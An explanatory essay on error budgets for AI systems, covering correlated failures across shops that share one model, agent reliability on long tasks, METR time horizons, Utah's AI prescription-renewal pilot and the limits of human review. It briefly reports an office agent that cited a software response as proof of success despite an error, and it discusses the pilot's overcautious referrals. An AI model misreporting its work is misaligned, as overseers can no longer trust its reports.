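Heavy traffic makes rare failures easier to measure. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a million takes 3 million clean cases, which the shop would need 30 months to collect. A service with a billion messages a day handles that many in about four minutes, but judging them is difficult. An automated grader that wrongly flags 3% of good messages would raise 30 million false alarms a day while looking for 1,000 real failures. Even if it wrongly flagged only one good message in a million, about half its alarms would be false.

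### When many firms depend on one model

Suppose 1,000 shops each have a 5% chance of exceeding their error budget in any month. If their systems fail independently, about 50 shops exceed it in a typical month. If they all use the same model and exceed their budgets only when a fault in it affects them all, then on average no shop exceeds its budget in 19 months out of 20, and all 1,000 do in the other month. Each shop exceeds its budget equally often in both cases, so it can't tell from its own failure rate which case it is in.

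The shared failure is worse because each shop's emergency plan can fail if the others use theirs at the same time. If they all try to hire temporary staff or switch to the same rival model on one day, the staffing agencies and the rival may not have enough capacity.

Shared models also remove people's alternatives. Suppose three lenders each wrongly reject 5% of good applicants. If their mistakes are independent, only one good applicant in 8,000 gets three rejections. If all three rely on the same model in the same way, one in 20 does, and applying to the other lenders doesn't help. Real lenders use different data and instructions, so the true figure will usually be in between.

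An advantage of a shared model is that a single repair can help everyone who uses it, but somebody has to notice the fault first. If a fault affects one case in 100,000, each shop has about one such error a month, and its reviewers will probably treat it as a one-off. Across 1,000 shops that is about 1,000 errors a month, enough for the developer to recognise the pattern if the shops report them. The contract should therefore require the shops to report suspected model faults and the developer to warn all its customers once it confirms one.

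## Changing the budget as systems act on their own

So far the shop's assistant has handled short cases, and a program has checked its refunds. Suppose the shop now lets it settle whole delivery disputes. It traces the parcel, writes to the courier, orders a replacement, refunds the postage and updates the records. Nobody approves these steps, so its mistakes take effect before anyone sees them. Staff can reverse some mistakes, such as a duplicate order, but not others, such as telling the courier to destroy a parcel that was only late.

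The shop's limit on harm doesn't need to change, because a wrong payment costs a customer the same whether or not a person approved it. But the assistant has to make fewer errors if nobody stops them on the way to the customer. The calculation is the same as for any other safeguard:

- permitted error rate = limit on harm ÷ share of errors that get past review

The table applies it to the 0.1% limit on serious errors, with invented figures for how many errors each kind of review stops.

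| Review of the assistant's actions | Errors stopped | Serious errors the assistant may attempt |
|---|---|---|
| A careful person approves each one | 90% | 1% of cases |
| A hurried person approves each one | 70% | 0.33% |
| Actions take effect after a day, and staff or customers spot a few errors | 20% | 0.125% |
| None | 0% | 0.1% |

An assistant's record under supervision can therefore be misleading. If the people approving every action catch 90% of serious errors, and 0.1% of customers still suffer one, then 1% will suffer one when the approvals stop. Before it removes the review, the shop has to grade the assistant's proposals as they were before anyone corrected them.

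Without review, the damage from a fault also depends on how quickly somebody notices it. The shop pays about 667 refunds a day. If a faulty update makes the assistant pay every refund twice, and staff notice after six hours, about 167 customers will have received double payments. A person approving refunds would probably have caught the error within the first few.

### More steps, more chances to fail

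If one wrong step ruins a task, and steps fail independently, a long task needs very reliable steps:

- permitted failure rate per step = 1 − (1 − budget)^(1 ÷ number of steps), or roughly budget ÷ number of steps

The assistant from the earlier retail example, which gets 0.46% of its actions wrong, does much worse on longer tasks.

| Steps in the task | Failure rate per step that a 2% budget permits | Tasks that fail if 0.46% of steps do |
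|---|---|---|
| 4.4 | 0.46% | 2% |
| 20 | 0.1% | 9% |
| 100 | 0.02% | 37% |

Both assumptions are doubtful. Agents can correct some of their errors. For example, an agent that orders the wrong size can read the confirmation and change the order before the customer sees the mistake. If an agent corrects 90% of its errors, the acceptable failure rate per step in a 100-step task rises from 0.02% to 0.2%.

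Agents can fix only the mistakes they notice, though. They get an error message when a command is rejected, but if they send a refund to the wrong account, they get the usual confirmation. The office agent that left an automatic email reply switched on even cited the software's response as proof that it had succeeded.

An agent can't repair a mistake in an irreversible step, so the number of irreversible steps matters more than the length of the task. If a 100-step dispute includes two payments, and a wrong payment is the only serious error possible, the 0.1% limit allows each payment to go wrong 0.05% of the time. The other 98 steps can be much less reliable, provided the agent checks its work before it pays.

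Agents also repeat errors, so one that misreads an order number at step 3 may use the wrong number in every later step. Suppose 0.1% of all steps are wrong in 20-step tasks. If the errors are independent, about 2% of tasks contain at least one. If errors always come in groups of ten within a task, only 0.2% of tasks contain any. A shop that counted failed tasks would count a tenth as many failures in the second case, although the agent had taken just as many wrong actions.

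The per-step figure is useful for planning, mainly because a team can see from it that success on short tasks is weak evidence of success on long ones. To decide whether an agent meets its budget, the team should grade it on complete tasks as long as those it will do in production.

### How long a task a model can finish

METR, an organisation that independently tests AI models, measures how their success rate falls as tasks get longer. It records how long skilled people need for each task in a set, most of them in software. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results to find the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, which METR calls the model's time horizon. This length is the time a person would need, which can be much longer than the time the model takes.

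The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

Few businesses could use an agent that fails half the time without supervision. Ord (2025), a philosopher at Oxford, proposes a simple way to estimate the task length for higher success rates in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* He assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured in human time, much as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in each minute:

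- chance of success = 0.5^(task length ÷ time horizon)

For a model with a 27-hour time horizon, the formula gives these lengths:

| Success rate | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours |
| 90% | 4.1 hours |
| 98% | 47 minutes |
| 99% | 23 minutes |
| 99.9% | 2.3 minutes |

An agent that succeeds half the time on tasks of more than three days' work would thus meet the shop's 2% budget only on tasks of up to 47 minutes. If the horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, agents would reach 99% success on eight-hour tasks in about 16 months.

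Ord found that a constant failure rate fitted METR's early results well, but left open whether it would hold for other tasks. METR also estimates the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, which can be used to check whether the failure rate is constant.

| Model | 50% success | 80% success, METR's estimate | 80% success, Ord's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 19 minutes |
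| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes | 93 minutes |

The formula was nearly right for the older model and more than three times too optimistic for the newer one. Claude Opus 4.5 failed short tasks more often than a constant failure rate would predict, given how well it did on long ones. A likely reason is that tasks differ in kind as well as length. If one in ten short tasks is beyond a model's ability, limiting task length won't raise its success rate to 99%.

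The two approaches differ even more at high success rates. For Claude Opus 4.5, Ord's formula predicts 99% success on tasks of about four minutes, while extending METR's type of curve predicts it on tasks of about seven seconds. Both figures are extrapolations from results around the middle of the curve rather than measurements, and the 23-minute figure for today's best models is no more certain. To confirm 99% success on 20-minute tasks, a team would have to test the agent on about 300 of them and see no failures.

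### When a 46% success rate is useful

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) reports how often agents used in the company's own work completed research tasks unaided. Of the tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, they completed an estimated 23% in March and 46% in October.

Under Ord's formula, a model with a 27-hour horizon would complete 93% of three-hour tasks. METR and OpenAI may have measured different models, and METR's figure comes from tasks with checkable answers, while requests from colleagues are often vague. Still, the gap between this prediction and OpenAI's result is a good reason not to base a budget for real work on a benchmark's time horizon. OpenAI's 46% also depends on which tasks its researchers choose to hand over. If they give better agents harder tasks, the rate could stay the same while the agents improve.

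A 46% success rate can save a lot of time when a failure costs nothing except the attempt. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, and the researcher does it by hand whenever the agent fails:

- average time with the agent = checking time + 54% × 3 hours

If checking takes 15 minutes, the average is about 1 hour 52 minutes, a saving of more than an hour per task. The agent stops saving time when checking takes more than about 1 hour 23 minutes. (This leaves out the cost of running the agent.)

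The researcher also has to recognise the failures. If one failure in ten looks convincing enough to pass, the researcher accepts a wrong result in 5.4% of tasks, and about one in ten accepted results is wrong.

OpenAI's success rates ranged from 25% for writing code that serves models to 79% for monitoring training runs. The monitoring failures may still be more worrying, because tests can expose bad code before anyone uses it, but when an agent overlooks a fault in a training run, there may be nothing for a person to check. Either rate would be far too low for the shop's delivery disputes, where failures reach customers directly.

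### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah has let an AI system renew prescriptions under a plan that reduces human review in stages. Doctronic, the company behind the system, signed an agreement with the state in October 2025 and launched the service in January 2026. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). For a year, regulators would not enforce certain rules that reserve renewals for licensed clinicians.

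The system may renew about 190 common drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days if a clinician has already prescribed them. It may not start a new drug, change a dose or handle controlled substances. A patient proves their identity and photographs the label or bottle. The system looks for a more recent prescription in Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records, and asks the patient about side effects, allergies, other medicines and changes in health. It then approves the renewal or passes the case to a physician.

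| Phase | Patients | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Doctronic must report how often physicians agree with its system, among other measures, but the signed terms don't set a minimum level of agreement. The state later tightened the first phase. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medications now needs 250 prescriptions of its own and the office's approval before it can advance.

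Press accounts of these rules differ from the signed agreement. Fortune (2026) reported in January that the 250 applied to each medication category, but the agreement set it at 250 patients in total. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the second phase as a check of 10% of cases, but the agreement requires physicians to review all of them. The rules for staged autonomy should be public and kept in one current version, so that people can tell whether a company has followed them.

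### The early results

In May, the state published results for the first five months. The table converts the percentages Fierce Healthcare reports into cases per 1,000 requests.

| Result | Cases |
|---|---|
| The system recommended renewal | 720 |
| – the first physician agreed | 655 |
| – only a second physician agreed | 43 |
| – neither agreed | 22 |
| The system passed the case to a physician | 280 |
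| – the physician agreed that this was necessary | 193 |
| – the physician found it overcautious | 87 |

The first physician agreed with 91% of recommended renewals, and at least one of two physicians agreed with 97%. Physicians who didn't agree usually wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, so the 9% that the first physician didn't agree with aren't all mistakes.

The 97% is harder to interpret, because a second physician reviewed only the cases the first had questioned. This can raise the agreement rate but not lower it. If second physicians had also reviewed the approved cases and questioned 5% of them, both physicians would have agreed with only about 86% of the recommendations.

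The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, gives a better comparison, reporting that physicians agreed with the system about as often as they agreed with each other. This is encouraging, but when physicians differ this often, their agreement is too crude to reveal a rare, dangerous error. The sample was also small, and the reviewers worked for Doctronic. The state has since started an independent evaluation.

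Overcaution can also harm patients, who may miss doses while they wait for a renewal. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) cites an estimate that links about 125,000 American deaths a year to people not taking their medicines as prescribed. In TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the state's AI office calls overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system. That is sensible as long as physicians are available to take the extra cases.

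The memorandum also describes information the system lacks without a patient's full health record, such as recent blood tests that show failing kidneys or a hospital's decision last week to stop the drug. A physician who judges the renewal from the information the system gathered lacks it too. At a board meeting in May, the chair, Smith, raised a similar concern about patients who leave out part of their medical history, according to the Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026).

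### The medical board's objection

On April 20, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the service went live. It argued that each renewal requires a clinician to reassess the patient, because the dose may need adjusting or a new drug may interact with the old one. Patients who keep renewing without assessment could stay on unsuitable treatment for months or years.

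The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that a physician was reviewing every refill decision, so the pilot already met the standard of care. They added that medical specialists had examined the plan before launch and that the state could change or cancel the pilot. They also objected that the board had acted outside a public meeting. Eleven of the board's 14 members had signed the letter, and on May 21 the members present voted unanimously to ratify it.

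The reply defends the first phase well, but the board's argument applies mainly to later phases, when physicians review renewals after the fact or not at all. The state's best argument on those phases, made in its memorandum, is that requiring a full health record would hold the AI to a standard that much existing care doesn't meet. Covering clinicians often approve ordinary renewals from a queue with little individual review, and Utah pharmacists may already dispense some emergency refills without asking the prescriber.

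The office admits that the comparison isn't a complete defence. A pharmacist may know the patient, and an emergency physician can examine them. Past records also matter most in long-term illness, which the pilot is meant for. The office therefore recommended encouraging patients to share their records or talk to a clinician, without requiring it.

It also proposed stricter rules for riskier drugs. Patients taking certain blood thinners, for instance, would answer questions about bleeding before each renewal, and any case with a worrying answer would go to a physician. The state has since removed flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, and butalbital, a headache drug, from the list. The office also wanted Doctronic to delete a clause under which it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice".

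Others object to how little evidence Utah had at the start. In Doctronic's main study, its diagnoses matched those of clinicians in about 80% of 500 telehealth consultations, but deciding whether to renew a drug is a different task. Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the state should have demanded data on refills before launch.

Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) describes a harm that counting wrong renewals would miss. Physicians use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in and check for other problems, and a system could reduce those visits even if it made every renewal decision correctly.

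The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* records that, about three months after launch, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents. Outside testers had found that the system might be vulnerable to manipulation. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because it planned to measure most of them in later phases. Seven months after launch, physicians were still reviewing every renewal.

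The programme has since grown to include pilots by three more companies, Legion, Nolla and August AI (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*). Doctronic's first term ran until October 2026. The state may grant up to two one-year extensions, but neither is automatic.

### What 250 reviews can show

The error rate could still be as high as about 1.2% after 250 reviews without an error, according to the rule of three. At that rate, every 10,000 renewals would include about 120 errors. Doctronic's founders told Fortune that tens of thousands of patients might use the system in its first year.

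Counting each medication group separately is still a clear improvement. If the groups are the agreement's nine drug classes, the state would get 2,250 reviews, and finding no errors in them would indicate an average error rate below 0.13%. Under the original rule, the first 250 patients might have included very few who took blood thinners, yet those drugs would have advanced with the rest.

The state also has to define what counts as an error. At 91% agreement, 250 reviews produce about 22 disagreements, so a rule that allowed none would keep every drug in the first phase indefinitely. A more useful rule would allow disagreements as long as none would have caused serious harm. The office can already base such a rule on Doctronic's risk rating for each disagreement. The ratings reported in the first months ranged from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk".

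Unlike the original Doctronic agreement, Utah's terms for newer pilots in which an AI system starts a treatment include both a tolerated failure rate and a required response to serious failures. One pilot, run by Nolla, treats mild acne with creams and gels. At first, two physicians must approve every prescription. Before the state relaxes this requirement, the system has to reach at least 95% agreement over hundreds of cases and miss no "hard stops", conditions such as pregnancy that must block a prescription. After a severe adverse event, the company must notify regulators within 24 hours and return to full review.

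Only patients with such a condition test the hard-stop rule, so it is less strict than it sounds. If one patient in ten has such a condition, 300 cases include 30 of these patients. If the system misses none of them, that shows only that its miss rate for these conditions is below about one in ten.

The later sampling is even weaker. Suppose five of 1,000 renewals in a month are harmful. A random 5% sample would include at least one of them 23% of the time, and a 10% sample 41% of the time. The patients would already have the drugs by then, so sampling can't protect them, though it can reveal a pattern over several months.

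### Rules for granting autonomy

Rabanser and colleagues advise requiring more reliability from agents that have more autonomy. Some inconsistency is acceptable in an assistant that suggests replies to an employee, because the employee picks the good ones. If the assistant sends the replies itself, the inconsistency reaches customers. The advice is right, but it doesn't cover what level of reliability to require or how to reach it.

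*The CASE Framework* proposes letting an agent earn autonomy by staying within a measured budget, which fills part of that gap. The shop allows 40 wrong payments a month on 20,000 refunds, or 0.2%. To test whether the agent meets that limit, people could approve every refund until 1,500 in a row had produced no wrong payment that got past the refund program. At 667 refunds a day, the test could end within three days. Utah's pilot needed months because it had far fewer cases, so a fixed trial period of, say, 90 days would test far more cases at the shop than in Utah.

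However, three days would include no holiday rush and perhaps no new kind of fraud, so the shop should require a minimum variety of cases as well as a minimum number.

It should also grant autonomy for each kind of action separately. With a single trust score, the assistant could gain permission to cancel orders by correctly answering thousands of questions about opening hours. Utah's change from 250 prescriptions overall to 250 in each group follows the same reasoning.

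Limits on the damage that one action can do still work if the error rate was measured incorrectly. Suppose the shop's average refund is $50, so it pays out about $33,000 a day. If a fault multiplied every refund by ten, the shop would lose about $300,000 in a day. With a cap of $100 per unapproved refund and $45,000 a day in total, it would lose at most $45,000 before payments stopped.

Caps don't stop small errors, and a thief can split one large claim into several small ones. A busy January could also trigger the daily limit even if nothing is wrong. Financial losses are also easier to cap than other harms. If the assistant could open records other than the current customer's, a single email could expose thousands of them.

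Delaying an action that nobody can reverse helps only if somebody knows it is pending. If the assistant's instruction to destroy a parcel takes effect after 24 hours, staff who know about it have a day to cancel it. Google's quota program waited several weeks before making its disastrous cut, but nobody had received a notice.

The shop should set damage limits first, since they work from the first day and need no data. It can then give the assistant more autonomy within those limits as its record improves. Where no cap or delay can contain the harm, the shop should keep requiring a person's approval, however good the record looks. Utah's office applies a similar principle when it chooses pilots, demanding more evidence when an error would do more harm or be harder to undo.

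### How far people can catch the errors

Human approval is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, especially when the system rarely makes mistakes. Reviewing 667 refunds a day at two minutes each takes about 22 hours, which is a day's work for about three people. If 0.2% of the refunds are wrong, each reviewer sees one wrong refund about every two days, after about 500 correct ones.

People are bad at finding things they rarely see. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, had volunteers look for target objects in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Checking a refund is a different task from searching an image, so the shop shouldn't assume its reviewers will miss 30% of errors. But it should expect them to miss a larger share as the assistant improves and errors become rarer.

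The shop can measure this by mixing known errors into the refunds its staff review and blocking their payment. Adding twenty a day would raise the share of wrong refunds that reviewers see from 0.2% to about 3%, which should also help them stay alert. After a month, the shop would know what share of the added errors they catch, to within about four percentage points. Utah could test its reviewing physicians in the same way. Without such a test, nobody can tell how much of the 91% agreement comes from independent judgement rather than from physicians accepting the system's suggestions.

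Even an attentive reviewer can't catch an error that the available information doesn't reveal. As with the refund program, information from another source helps most, so a reviewer who phones the warehouse is much more useful than one who rereads the conversation.

Review can also fail when a bad update sends staff more cases than they can handle. The assistant might normally pass 5% of its cases to staff, or 167 a day. If an update raises that to 15%, staff receive 500 cases a day, and a team that can handle 200 falls behind by another 300 each day. Its members will be tempted to approve cases without reading them. The shop should decide in advance how long the queue can get before it restricts what the assistant does.

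For these reasons, the shop should include human review in its calculations only at a catch rate it has measured. Aviation practice is more cautious and does not assign probabilities to crew errors, as in Pai's braking example.

Pharmacists are a further human check in Utah's pilot. Doctronic has to label the renewals its system generates, and a pharmacist can send any of them to one of the company's physicians. Pharmacists may know the patient or notice a pattern in the medicines the patient collects, so they can catch errors that a physician reading the system's notes would miss. But Doctronic's own proposal describes pharmacists as overburdened, and a pharmacist who has filled hundreds of correct AI renewals will find it as hard to stay alert as the people approving the shop's refunds.
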